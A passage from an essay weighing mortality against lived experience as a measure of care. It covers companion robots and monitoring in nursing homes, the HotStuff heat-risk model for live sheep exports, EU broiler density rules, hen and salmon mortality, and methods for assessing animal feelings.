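Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as the apathy and hallucinations that often come with dementia, improved significantly. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.44 means that the average person in the robot group did better than about 67% of the comparison group. That would be a worthwhile benefit, but leaving out a single trial made the result non-significant in five cases out of six. The result could also be due to chance. If robots had no effect and the seven outcomes tested were unrelated, at least one would still look significant about 30% of the time.

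The result for quality of life is even less certain. The average person with a robot would do better than 76% of the comparison group at the top of the interval, but better than only 34% at the bottom. The trials are therefore consistent with a moderate benefit, no effect or some harm. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

They chose the outcomes beforehand, so researchers may have recorded deaths even though the list doesn't include them. But counting deaths would have been of little use in most of these studies, which had about 73 participants on average. If a fifth of a nursing home's residents die each year, we would expect one or two deaths per group in a ten-week trial with 36 people in each group. Studies of humanoid robots are often even smaller. In *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026)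 found 59 studies, 34 of which had 25 participants or fewer.

Deaths can still distort the mood scores. In the invented home, the average rose because 20 unhappy residents died. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* mentions a three-month robot study in which several participants left or died and others joined late.

### A robot seal, switched on and off

The largest PARO trial that Kim and Jeon include took place in Queensland, Australia, with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. Researchers randomly assigned whole homes to one of three groups, in which residents received PARO, a PARO with its robotic functions disabled, or their usual care.

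*How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* describes 15-minute sessions held on Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons for ten weeks. A research assistant handed the resident a robot seal and let them do what they liked with it. In many other robot studies, a trained person leads the session, and residents may simply enjoy that person's attention.

The switched-off seal is a good comparison because it is just as soft and arrives with the same visitor at the same time of day. If residents do better with the working robot, its sounds and movements are probably responsible.

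In a trial reported in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues compared the robotic seal PARO with a switched-off PARO and with usual care. Residents with the working seal looked at it more and talked more than those with the switched-off one, but their mood was no better. On video, residents with PARO showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care, though a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the three groups. The robotics held residents' attention, but much of the emotional benefit may have come from having something soft to hold, and a plush toy costs far less than PARO.

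Some residents also wore armbands that recorded movement. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* reports larger decreases in step counts, by day and by night, and in daytime activity. Fewer steps at night probably mean better rest. Fewer steps during the day are harder to interpret, because a resident who walks less may be calmer or may just spend more time in a chair. Someone who counts pacing as a symptom will record either as an improvement.

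Averages also hide differences between residents. The review of digital technologies cites an analysis in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more from PARO. Its researchers advised against using PARO for severe agitation, even though staff most want help with very agitated residents.

### Comfort that rests on a false belief

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines?*, object to relying on robots for this kind of comfort even when it works. They argue that people want to be loved and cared for, not just to believe that they are, and that a robot cannot care about anyone. If a resident feels better because she thinks the seal is fond of her, her comfort depends on a mistake, and on their view she has gained nothing of real value. Their argument resembles Nozick's experience machine argument. If they are right, a mood questionnaire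 can show a large improvement when the resident has not really benefited.

One reply is that comfort from a robot need not involve a false belief. Adults cry at films without thinking the characters exist, and a resident can stroke a toy seal for the feel of it. The Queensland results give this reply some support. The working seal does much more than the switched-off one to suggest that it is alive and responding, so if false belief were the main source of comfort, one would expect it to improve mood more. (The support is limited, since someone with dementia may take a motionless toy for a live animal too.)

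The robot can also lead to more contact with people. The review of social robotics describes an 18-month study of 30 residents in which one group met PARO and the other a stuffed lion. Residents talked more to PARO than to the lion and reported less loneliness. Both groups also interacted more with the staff.

A hedonist would go further and say that relief from fear is good for the person who was afraid, whatever caused the relief. For someone with advanced dementia, the comfort should at least have some value, because the alternative may be distress or a sedative. In another study in the review of digital technologies, people with severe dementia who took part in nurse-led PARO groups had stable quality of life and used less psychotropic medication. They seem to have gained something. The objection is stronger for a resident who is lonely but mentally sharp, and who would feel humiliated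 to learn that staff had let her believe the seal loved her.

The objection is strongest where a robot replaces people. *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* notes that companion robots can give carers a rest. This is good if the carers come back refreshed, but bad if the manager then cuts their hours. A mood score taken during a robot session would look the same in both cases, because it doesn't reflect the visits lost during the rest of the week.

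### Japanese nursing homes

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston have studied robots across whole nursing homes instead of in sessions. Their two main papers have nearly identical titles. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025) uses surveys they ran in 2020 and 2022. The August 2026 paper, written with Ellie Xi, uses a national survey from 2017 and first circulated as a working paper in 2021, so it is not a follow-up or a replication of the 2025 study.

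| | 2025 paper | August 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Own surveys, 2020 and 2022 | National survey, 2017 |
| Nursing homes | 265 | 857 |
| Method | Compares homes over time, adjusting for other differences | Uses regional differences in robot subsidies |
| Outcomes for residents | Restraint, pressure ulcers, falls | None |

In the 2025 study, homes that adopted more robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores from lying or sitting too long in one position. The link was strongest for monitoring robots, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night, based on an earlier version of the paper.

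Monitoring could plausibly have these effects. If a sensor alerts staff as soon as a resident starts getting up, they have less need to tie the resident down. Lifting aids and easier working conditions may also give staff more time to turn people in bed.

But better-run homes may buy more robots. In the 2017 data, 68% of homes with robots had a human resources manager, compared with 58% of the others, and 59% were raising wages to keep staff, compared with 45%. Lee and colleagues adjusted for management practices and had data from two dates, which helps, but not if a new manager bought sensors and banned restraints in the same year.

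The 2026 paper better separates cause from correlation. Some Japanese prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots per nursing home than others, apparently for reasons unrelated to the homes' staffing, so comparing homes by the size of the subsidy plan is a little like running an experiment. By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, and the added staff were all on flexible, often part-time contracts. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

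These estimates seem too large. In a direct comparison adjusted for other differences, homes with robots had only 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses than homes without them. The survey also counted workers rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-time workers would appear to have added staff.

Eggleston and colleagues suggest that if robots make it easier to keep staff, care has probably improved or at least not got worse. This is plausible, but they had no data on how residents fared, and they describe the 2025 results as correlational. The evidence about residents therefore still comes from a weaker method than the evidence about staff.

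### Restraints and pressure ulcers as measures of quality

Lee told The Robot Report that the long-term care industry widely uses rates of restraint use and pressure ulcers to measure how patients fare. Both reflect patients' experience more directly than a death rate does. Pressure ulcers hurt, and they often develop because nobody has moved an immobile resident for too long. A restraint takes away freedom of movement, which most people want the whole time it is on. Staff can count both, like deaths, without a questionnaire.

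Restraint use and pressure ulcers each reflect only a small part of a resident's life. A home could have no restraints and no ulcers because its staff are kind and attentive, or because they turn residents on schedule and otherwise ignore them.

Nursing homes that rarely use restraints can also keep residents still in other ways. *Longitudinal Impact of APRNs on Nursing Home Quality Measures* gives baseline figures for several groups of homes in Missouri. In three of the groups, totaling 67 homes, the average rate of restraint was only about 1%, but the average rate of antipsychotic use was between 18% and 23%. Some residents need these drugs. Others may get them because they are restless, and staff have no need to restrain a sedated resident who no longer tries to stand up. The Missouri homes report both rates, which should be read together.

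American nursing homes report a set of such measures. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Enhanced Electronic Health Record* (Barrett, Allen and colleagues, 2025) used 18 of them to test an AI feature in record-keeping software that alerts staff about particular residents and shows managers how the home is doing overall. Over 11 quarters, the researchers compared 94 homes that had the feature with 124 that used the same software without it. They looked at whether the first group improved more than the second, so that a home's starting level would not count for or against it.

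Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that 16 of the 18 measures improved more in the homes with the AI feature. This comparison is fair only if the two groups were changing at a similar rate beforehand, and 11 of the 16 measures passed a check for that. Among those 11, falls with major injury decreased by 9% (95% interval 1% to 17%), and the measure of residents needing help with daily activities decreased by 22% (15% to 29%).

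If the second figure is right, it matters more for most residents than the first, because residents wash and dress every day and serious falls are rare. But the homes chose whether to have the feature, and those that did may have been keener to improve. Most of the measures also come from assessments that the homes record, so software that prompts staff about those assessments could change what they write down as well as how residents fare.

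### Safety at the cost of freedom

Belting a resident into a wheelchair is a clear example of giving up quality of life for safety, and it might not make the resident safer. A resident who sits all day loses strength and balance, and may get hurt struggling against the belt.

Comparing restrained and unrestrained residents can't show whether restraint prevents injuries, because staff restrain the people they expect to fall. Köpke and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in 36 German nursing homes, published in 2012. Half the homes received training and support to use fewer restraints. After six months, staff in those homes restrained about 23% of residents, compared with 29% in the others, and falls and fractures did not differ significantly. In the Japanese study, homes with more robots used fewer restraints and also had fewer night falls. Restraint may still prevent some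 injuries, but both studies are evidence against the idea that reducing it leads to many more injuries.

Suppose a resident has two years to live. Her quality of life is 0.5 if she walks about freely and 0.4 if staff keep her in a chair. A serious fall would come halfway through, on average, and reduce her quality to zero for the rest of her life, which counts the same here as a fall that killed her. If p is the chance of such a fall when she walks freely, her average quality is 0.5 − 0.25p. Even if the chair prevents every serious fall, it is better only if p is above 40%. If it prevents half of them, p has to be above 67%.

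A milder precaution is much easier to justify. If a bed sensor lowers the resident's quality of life by 0.02 and prevents half the falls, it is worth having once p is above about 15%. Whether to protect the resident or accept the risk therefore depends on how likely a fall is, how much the precaution reduces that risk, and how much the resident minds it.

The case for protecting residents also rests partly on what they experience. A broken hip can mean surgery, months of pain and never walking alone again, so a resident who values her freedom has a reason to want some protection. Someone with dementia may not understand that a wet floor is dangerous or that it is freezing outside, and respecting a choice means less when the person doesn't know what they are choosing.

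On the other hand, restriction is certain to harm residents every day, while the fall it is meant to prevent may never happen. A resident with two years left to live has less future to protect than a 30-year-old. Competent adults outside care homes are free to ski and ride motorcycles, and moving into a home is no reason to lose the right to take much smaller risks. Homes also have an incentive to put safety ahead of freedom, because families and regulators ask questions after a fracture but seldom when a resident is bored.

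Sensors can ease this conflict or make it worse. A radar unit might let staff stop checking on a resident every two hours, so that she sleeps through the night. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said that using them had reduced visits to residents' rooms. A resident who slept badly would welcome fewer visits, but one who looked forward to them would not.

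Being watched all the time can be bad in itself. A resident who knows there is a camera may stop singing in the bath or having visitors in her room. If she doesn't know, the camera won't affect her mood scores. The dispute over whether she has still lost something is the same as the one about the seal. Anyone who thinks undetected deception can harm people should probably think the same of undetected surveillance.

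Researchers who evaluate monitoring tend not to look for these drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Digital Health Platform and Wearable Devices Improve Outcomes* tested wearable trackers in six American assisted-living communities. It measured hospital stays, falls, how long residents stayed in the community and how quickly staff responded, but not what it was like to wear a tracker all day.

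Counting deaths would not reveal much about fall prevention either. *Watching without walls*, a review of remote monitoring of hospital patients, cites an American study in which patients who fell stayed in hospital for a median of 12 days and the others for 7. In both groups, 12% died. (Patients who stay longer also have more time to fall, so the falls may not explain all of the extra days.)

Even a count of falls can mislead. In the Japanese study, mobility robots were associated with more falls. Lee and colleagues think problems can arise when frail residents use new technology to move about more. A home judged on its number of falls would have a reason to put the robots away and to lock the door to the garden. But if residents walk twice as much and fall a third more often, each hour of walking has become safer. Dividing falls by time spent walking would show whether a home had made walking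 safer or had just stopped residents from walking. The bed sensors and armbands already in use could help to estimate that time.

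## Animal deaths as a test of care on ships and farms

For some ships and farms, regulators use death rates to decide in advance how tightly animals may be packed, and the animals that survive have to live with the crowding. Australia used a forecast of deaths to limit the number of sheep that exporters could load onto a deck. The European Union (EU) uses deaths in earlier flocks to decide how many chickens a farmer may keep in a shed.

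### How a computer model filled a sheep ship

Sheep shipped from Western Australia to the Persian Gulf spend two to three weeks at sea. From May to October they sail from cool weather into hot, humid weather, and their body heat warms the decks further. In 2003 exporters began planning these voyages with HotStuff, a program that estimates the risk of animals dying from heat. Although HotStuff combines physics with weather statistics and does not learn from experience, it partly determined the animals' surroundings, so the sheep were AI-managed beings.

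Exporters had to show that a voyage had less than a 2% chance of a "5% mortality event", according to the Department of Agriculture's *Final report by the Heat Stress Risk Assessment Technical Reference Panel* (2019). In such an event, 5% of a group of similar sheep on a deck die.

The calculation uses wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Evaporation cools the cloth much as panting cools a sheep, and both work badly in humid air. Ferguson, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Livestock Export Heat Stress Risk Assessment Model (HotStuff)*, explain the method, which has four steps:

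1. Past weather records give the likely range of outside wet-bulb temperatures for the route and season.
2. The program adds the warming that the sheep themselves cause.
3. It compares the result with the mortality limit, the wet-bulb temperature above which an animal of that type dies. The limit is lower for sheep that are fat, woolly or used to cold weather.
4. If the risk is too high, it runs the second step backwards to find how many sheep the deck can take.

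The warming in the second step is

ΔT = 3.6 × C × M × h / (ρ × PAT)

where M is the weight of sheep per square metre, h is the heat each kilogram gives off (3.2 watts), and ρ is the density of air. PAT, or pen air turnover, is the hourly flow of air per square metre of pen, and C converts the added heat into a rise in wet-bulb temperature. Solving for the weight of sheep gives

M = ρ × PAT × ΔT / (3.6 × C × h)

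So the permitted load is proportional to the permitted warming. If a full deck is 3°C warmer than the air outside, limiting the warming to 1.5°C halves the permitted load.

Deaths are hard to forecast, even though they are easy to count. Heating flocks of sheep until they die would be unethical, so HotStuff's developers had only four sets of data on Merinos, some from disasters at sea. They had to assume the shape of the curve relating temperature to deaths. The 2019 panel thought the research on heat stress was probably at least as robust as the research on lethal temperatures.

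The inputs were also unreliable. Stacey (2017), in *HotStuff V5*, reports that nobody had independently checked the ventilation figures for every ship, and that the voyage weather data contained a "spurious one degree offset". Ferguson and colleagues had described this offset as a reduction of 1°C and asked for more evidence for it. On a deck where a full load of sheep causes 3°C of warming, a third of the sheep would account for 1°C.

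Ferguson and colleagues declined to judge the 5% limit, calling it "more of an ethical, political and economic question". The limit was generous. In August 2017, about 2,400 of the roughly 64,000 sheep on the *Awassi Express* died on the way to the Middle East. Footage of the sheep caused a national scandal when it aired on Australian television the next April. Yet the death rate for the whole ship was 3.8%, below the limit, though it may have been higher on some decks.

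### Between heat stress and death

After the footage aired, the government commissioned a review from Michael McCarthy, a vet, who recommended assessing voyages by the animals' welfare instead of by deaths. He also wanted to lower the death rate at which exporters must report, from 2% to 1%, according to Voices for Animals' copy of the *Independent Review of Conditions for the Export of Sheep*.

The 2019 panel, three animal scientists and a shipping specialist, advised replacing the model's mortality limit with the heat stress threshold, the wet-bulb temperature above which a sheep can no longer keep its body temperature steady. HotStuff's developers had already estimated these thresholds, but the program did not use them to limit loads.

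The table gives both temperatures for a shorn Merino, or a hairy Awassi, that weighs 40 kg and is used to mild weather.

| Sheep | Heat stress threshold (°C) | Mortality limit (°C) | Gap (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merino adult | 30.6 | 35.5 | 4.9 |
| Merino lamb | 26.7 | 35.2 | 8.5 |
| Awassi adult | 31.9 | 36.1 | 4.2 |
| Awassi lamb | 28.6 | 35.9 | 7.3 |

At temperatures within the gap, a sheep overheats but usually survives. Weak animals may start to die a degree or two below the mortality limit, but most of the gap is lower than that. Lambs have the widest gap because they overheat at much lower temperatures than adults but die at nearly the same temperature. A limit based on deaths therefore protects lambs least from heat stress.

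Suppose the air outside reaches 29°C and a full load adds 3°C, so the deck reaches 32°C. If adult Merinos start to die in large numbers at 34°C, a limit based on deaths permits a full load. A limit based on their heat stress threshold permits only 1.6°C of warming, or 53% of a full load. The outside air is already 2.3°C above the heat stress threshold for Merino lambs, so the exporter could not load any.

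The threshold is still a physiological measure. At roughly this threshold, a sheep's body temperature is 0.5 to 1°C above normal and it pants with its mouth open, at 121 to 192 breaths a minute. The panel considered this unacceptable but wrote that how the animal feels about it is "unknown". Panting that hard for days is very probably unpleasant, but the threshold can't show how unpleasant, or whether a sheep kept at 33°C feels twice as bad as one kept at 31°C.

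The threshold also does not account for how long the heat lasts. On land, sheep may pant with open mouths on a hot afternoon and recover overnight, but ships near the equator stay hot at night. The panel did not know how much cooling a sheep needs to recover, or for how long, and recommended more research.

### What Australia adopted

The government chose a simpler remedy. From 2020 it banned sheep from leaving by sea for the Middle East between 1 June and 14 September, with longer bans for Qatar and Oman, according to the Department of Agriculture, Water and the Environment's *Regulation of live sheep exports to, or through, the Middle East*. Sheep leaving at other times from May to October had to have short wool and not be too fat.

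The government also dropped the requirement to use HotStuff for sheep during those months. Space rules introduced in 2018 already gave sheep more room than the program required, so its limit based on deaths no longer had any effect.

The panel's advice would have meant a six-month ban until the model was revised. The department thought this would effectively remove the risk of heat stress, while the shorter ban would make the risk "very low" and cost farmers and exporters less. The department openly accepted some heat stress to keep more of the trade.

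Officials set the dates to avoid voyages with a heat stress risk of 5% or more, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2022). The panel had recommended 2%. Officials also used an outside temperature threshold of 29°C, which typically means 30 to 32°C on deck. Most of that range is above the standard adult Merino's threshold of 30.6°C, and all of it is far above the lamb's. Exporters told the panel that most of the sheep they ship are lambs, though the trade's definition of a lamb may include some animals that tolerate heat as well as adults.

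The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Review of live sheep exports by sea* (2022) examined all 15 voyages to the Middle East in the northern summers of 2019 to 2021. Nobody reported deaths from heat stress, so all 15 voyages would have had a perfect score on a test based on heat deaths. But on nine of them, people on board reported panting or other responses to heat, and about 4% of some 430,000 temperature readings on the sheep decks were 30°C or higher.

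The panting reports are imperfect. Independent observers generally scored panting higher than the accredited vets did for the same pens, and the ships used several different scoring systems. Counting deaths avoids such disagreements.

The death rate of sheep on summer voyages fell by 77.5% after the rules changed, to about 0.2%. The department acknowledges that low mortality does not prove good welfare, but argues that such a large fall probably means less illness and suffering. That seems right, because the heat that killed some sheep must have distressed many more, and the ban removed the hottest voyages. But the inference is only useful while deaths are falling from a high level. Once almost no sheep die of heat, a ship full of panting sheep can have the same death rate as one where the sheep are comfortable.

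For animals on their way to slaughter, deaths may also be a small part of the harm. Suppose a ship carries 1,000 sheep, due for slaughter two weeks after a 20-day voyage. Seven die halfway through, so each loses 24 days of life. At a quality of 0.3, their combined loss equals about 50 days at a quality of 1. If heat lowers the quality of life of all 1,000 from 0.3 to −0.2 for three days, the loss equals 1,500 days at a quality of 1, about 30 times as much. The seven sheep also suffer as they die, but this would not make up the difference. In such a case, deaths matter mainly as a sign that the other animals may be suffering.

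Australian law prohibits live sheep exports by sea from 1 May 2028, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Phase out of live sheep exports by sea*. gCaptain's *Australia To Ban Live Sheep Exports By Sea From May 2028* reports that exports had already fallen from 5.92 million sheep a year to about 652,000 in the two decades to 2022–23. Australia exported about 319,000 sheep by sea in 2025.

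Beef Central's *New live export State of the Industry report released* (2026) reports that 0.13% of the sheep exported by sea or air in 2025 died, the second-lowest rate on record. The lowest was in 2024, the year the ban became law. Cattle exports continue, and more than half of the cattle consignments in 2025 had no deaths.

### Crowding as a reward for low mortality

The EU has a similar rule for broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. It limits the weight of birds per square metre of floor, in three steps:

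- Any farm may keep up to 33 kg.
- A farm may keep up to 39 kg if it documents its equipment and controls the air in the shed. For example, ammonia must stay below about 20 parts per million at the height of the birds' heads.
- A farm may keep up to 42 kg if it also has a record of low mortality.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007) sets the limit for the last step at

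maximum mortality = 1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days

The limit is 3.52% for birds slaughtered at 42 days (1% + 2.52%), 3.1% at 35 days and 4.36% at 56 days. At least seven consecutive flocks from a shed must stay below the limit, which takes about a year. Inspectors must also have found no breaches in the past two years, and the farmer must follow a guide to good practice. If mortality was too high, the authorities can still allow the extra birds when the farmer shows that the cause was exceptional or out of their control.

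If each bird weighs 2.5 kg, the three steps allow 13.2, 15.6 and 16.8 birds per square metre. At the highest density, each bird has a floor area slightly smaller than a sheet of A4 paper.

The rule is sensible in one way, because a farmer who loses few birds is probably competent, and a competent farmer can manage a crowded shed better than a careless one. The seven-flock requirement also makes it hard to qualify by luck. But the reward for good care is permission to crowd the birds more, which may make their lives worse in ways the test might not detect.

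Marian Dawkins and colleagues tested how stocking density affects broiler chickens in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2004. Ten producers raised 2.7 million birds at five densities, from 30 to 46 kg per square metre. Mortality did not rise with density, but at the highest densities birds jostled each other more and fewer of them walked really well. Differences between producers in conditions such as humidity and temperature affected welfare more than density did, which is evidence against relying on density limits alone.

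A farmer could meet a mortality limit with a very lame flock. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported that, of 51,000 British broilers with an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. The share that walked poorly was almost eight times the 3.52% mortality limit for birds of 42 days. Breeds and farms have changed since 2008, so today's figure may be quite different.

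The limit may even discourage farmers from ending a lame bird's suffering. The EU counts birds that farmers cull as well as those that die on their own, which stops farmers from hiding deaths by killing sick birds first. But it also gives a farmer close to the limit a reason to leave a lame bird alive until slaughter. Recording culls separately, with the reason for each, would help show which farms cull promptly and which have many sick birds.

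Survival has little effect on the total. If mortality falls from 4% to 3%, and deaths are spread evenly over the birds' lives, the average bird lives only 0.5% longer. If the birds' lives are good on balance, a drop of about 0.5% in quality cancels the gain. This calculation leaves out the suffering of the birds that die, and whatever made them ill may also affect the survivors.

The density rule may soon change. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority advised a maximum of 11 kg per square metre, about a quarter of the current top limit. Goodlede's *EU Cage-Free Farming Legislation Moves Closer to Reality* reports that the European Commission planned to propose new rules for broilers and laying hens by the end of 2026. Any proposal would still need approval and would probably give farmers time to adapt.

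### Hunger that keeps birds alive

The conflict between survival and experience is harder to avoid with broiler breeders, the parents of broilers. They have the enormous appetite that makes their chicks grow fast, but have to live for more than a year instead of about six weeks. If they eat as much as they want, many become obese and lame, lay fewer fertile eggs and die early. Farmers therefore restrict their food, most severely while the birds are growing.

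In experiments published in 1993, John Savory and colleagues found that growing breeder birds on a commercial ration ate a quarter to a half as much as birds with unlimited food. The restricted birds were more than three times as motivated to work for food as birds that normally ate freely but had gone without food for three days. Restricted birds also pace, peck at objects and drink too much.

Birds on restricted feed survive better and lay more eggs, but neither measure reflects their hunger. Suppose that unlimited food would kill an extra 30 of every 100 birds, spread evenly over their lives. The flock would lose about 15% of its total time alive. Restriction would then be better for lifetime welfare only if hunger lowered quality of life by less than about 15% compared with the free-fed birds. Free-fed birds suffer from lameness and obesity, however, so their quality of life may be poor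 too, which weakens the case for feeding them more.

Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta have developed a feeding station that identifies and weighs each bird, and feeds it only if it is below its target weight. Birds can eat several small meals a day instead of competing for one large one, which may be less stressful. But the station still feeds birds according to weight, so a bird can be on target and very hungry. Adding fibre to the feed gives the birds more to eat, although scientists disagree about how much it reduces hunger. Breeding birds with smaller appetites looks more promising because it could improve both survival and comfort, though their chicks would grow more slowly.

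### Hens in cages and aviaries

Egg producers have long defended cages partly by arguing that fewer hens die in them. This is plausible because small groups on wire floors have less contact with droppings, and a hen that starts pecking others can reach only a few of them. In an aviary, an indoor system with several levels and no cages, hens can dust-bathe and move around freely, but disease and cannibalism can spread through thousands of birds.

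In a 2016 analysis of 3,851 flocks, Claire Weeks and colleagues found higher mortality in loose housing than in cages, which supported the producers' claim. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Elsa Negro-Calduch and Wladimir Alonso (2021) published a larger meta-analysis, *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems*, covering 6,040 commercial flocks and 176 million hens in 16 countries. They found that mortality in aviaries had fallen by 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points with each year of experience since 2000, and that in recent years it no longer differed from mortality in cages.

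At that rate, ten years of experience would reduce mortality by 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Much of the earlier difference may therefore have come from farmers' inexperience and birds bred for cages. The data are observational, so the farms that adopted aviaries later may have differed in other ways. A farmer who is new to aviaries may still lose more birds at first. But the results are good evidence against the claim that keeping hens out of cages *inevitably* kills more of them.

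Even a lasting difference in mortality would not show which system is better for hens. Suppose 5% of hens die in cages and 10% in aviaries, evenly over the laying period. The average caged hen lives about 2.6% longer, so quality of life in the aviary needs to be only about 2.6% higher to make up for it. If life in a cage is below the neutral point, living longer makes the cage worse for the hen. The strongest welfare argument against a high-mortality aviary is that cannibalism and disease are terrible ways to die, and that many survivors have probably been pecked or ill too.

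The European Commission plans to ban cages for laying hens, Harvey reported in November (*EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*, 2026). Leaked plans would give producers a 12-year transition, until 2040 (FarmingUK, *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, 2026). A court ruling later in November added to the pressure for a wider ban on caging farm animals (Euronews, *Is Europe finally getting closer to banning caged farm animals?*, 2026).

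### A mortality target for salmon

Norwegian salmon farms have a death rate that would be unacceptable on a ship carrying sheep. The Norwegian Veterinary Institute counted 57.8 million salmon deaths in sea pens in 2024, a mortality rate of 15.4%. Salmon often spend more than a year at sea, and if the risk stays constant, a fish kept there for 16 months has about a 20% chance of dying. The Norwegian government wants to reduce mortality to 5%.

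Mortality is more informative on fish farms than on the sheep ships. Disease, injuries and poor water kill many of the fish and also harm those that survive. Individual fish are difficult to watch in a pen that may hold 200,000. A farm that reduced its mortality from 15% to 5% by preventing disease would almost certainly have improved the lives of its fish.

Farms could also approach the target in ways that help the fish less. They could slaughter sick fish early so that the fish count as harvest, though early slaughter may be a kindness to a fish that is already dying. They could also keep young fish in tanks on land for longer, which moves some deaths out of the sea figures. Many farms use "cleaner fish", such as lumpfish, to eat the lice on the salmon. Cleaner fish die in large numbers, and a target for salmon deaths does not count them.

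Salmon that survive treatment for lice may still suffer from it. To meet legal limits on lice, some farms pump their salmon through warm water. When Jonatan Nilsson and colleagues (2019) put salmon into water at 28°C or above, the fish swam faster, hit the tank walls and shook their heads, which suggests pain. Some fish die after such treatments. A farm that learned to prevent these deaths would lower its mortality, but each treatment might hurt just as much.

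### When deaths are good evidence

In *Moving beyond mortality*, Brown (2021) makes the livestock exporters' case for keeping mortality as the central measure. Brown, then chief executive of the industry research body LiveCorp, agrees with critics that mortality should not be the only measure, but argues that it is "indisputable", that many health and welfare problems increase it, and that the alternatives are unwieldy. One report offered the industry 364 possible indicators, and people disagree about how to weight them. LiveCorp depends on the trade, but these points are reasonable. Some experts on dairy cows also rank mortality first among the indicators of a herd's welfare.

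Michael Walker, Georgia Mason and colleagues (2012) argue in *Negative affective states and their effects on morbidity, mortality and longevity* that bad feelings themselves shorten lives. In humans, depression and long-term stress are associated with earlier death, partly through effects on the heart and immune system. If the same is true of other animals, a group that dies young despite good food and veterinary care may have been unhappy for a long time. Lifespan would then reflect an animal's whole experience, including the many moments that observers miss.

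Ros Clubb, Mason and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2008 that female African elephants born in zoos lived for a median of 17 years, compared with 56 years for those that died of natural causes in a Kenyan national park. The zoo elephants had vets and faced no predators or droughts, so something about their lives was probably very bad for them. Stress and obesity are possible causes, but the death figures don't show which mattered more.

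This argument is much weaker for most farm animals, because people kill them long before stress could age them. Even if a broiler is miserable for all 42 days of its life, the stress has little time to kill it. That may be why jostling and walking changed with density in the *Nature* experiment while mortality did not.

Dairy cows live for years, so their deaths could in principle reveal more about their care, but farmers decide when most of them die. A farmer who puts down a badly lame cow the same day adds a death to the farm's record, while one who leaves her in pain for a month and then sends her to slaughter does not. To compare farms fairly, an inspector would need to know why each cow left the herd and how long she had been ill, as well as how many died.

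## Measuring how farm animals feel, by observers and by sensors

Death records leave out most of what the surviving animals feel, and animals can't fill in questionnaires. Researchers therefore infer feelings from what animals choose, how they react to ambiguous signals, how they behave and how their bodies respond. Imagining an animal's life is an unreliable way to judge how it feels. Browning's *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare* lists scores that various authors gave to farm animals' lives, based on living conditions and their own judgement. Three of them gave meat chickens +3, −6 and −8, so they disagreed even about whether the birds' lives are above or below the neutral point.

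### Preference and effort tests

In a preference test, an animal chooses between options, such as a wire floor and a floor covered with litter, and researchers record where it spends its time. The result only ranks the options, and a hen that prefers one floor may still dislike both.

Effort tests measure how much an animal wants something by making it harder to get. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2001, Georgia Mason and colleagues let caged mink push through weighted doors to reach various resources. The mink worked harder for a pool of water than for any other resource. Shutting the mink out of the pool raised their cortisol, a stress hormone, about as much as depriving them of food. Food is a useful comparison because few people doubt that hunger is unpleasant.

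Choices can also be evidence of pain. In 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered broilers two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than birds that walked normally, and the lamest birds ate the most. This is only one experiment, but it supports treating gait as a sign of both how a bird feels and how well its legs work.

But animals choose what they want now, which may be bad for them over their whole lives, as the appetite of broiler breeders shows. They may also avoid something better because it is unfamiliar.

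### Mood, hormones and brain scans

A judgement-bias test measures an animal's general mood. In a version Browning describes, the animal learns that a light on the right means food and a light on the left means something unpleasant, such as a puff of air in the face. Researchers then switch on a light in the middle. An animal in a good mood tends to act as if food is coming, while one in a bad mood tends to act as if the air puff is coming. Researchers have found such biases in mammals, birds, fish and honeybees.

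If hens from one barn approach the middle light in 70% of trials and hens from another in 50%, the first group is probably in a better mood. The test doesn't show whether either group's mood is good, because nobody knows how often hens in a neutral mood would approach the light. It also takes a lot of training, which animals may enjoy, so the trained hens may be happier than the rest of the flock. Tests of how much attention an animal pays to threats need no training, but they are less developed.

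Heart rate and cortisol are easier to measure but harder to interpret, because both can rise with excitement as well as fear. Brain scans might eventually measure the strength of a feeling more directly, but for now they are expensive, and most animals have to be restrained in the scanner, which may cause the distress that the scan detects. Browning thinks changes in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and emotion, are a more promising record of long-term mood.

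### Validating an indicator of a hidden feeling

To check a cheap thermometer, one can compare it with a good one. No instrument reads an animal's feelings directly, so there is nothing equivalent to compare a hen's calls or cortisol with. Browning (2023), in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, proposes a way round this. It relies on the difference between indicators that cause feelings, such as food or space, and indicators that are effects of feelings, such as calls or posture. The method has four steps, and an experiment with goats by Elodie Briefer and colleagues (2015) illustrates the first three:

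1. Start with a plausible assumption about a cause or an effect. The goat researchers assumed that reaching food feels better than seeing it out of reach.
2. Vary the cause and look for matching changes in possible effects. They recorded the goats' ear positions, calls and heart rates.
3. Repeat the test with a different assumption. They also compared goats in company with goats on their own.
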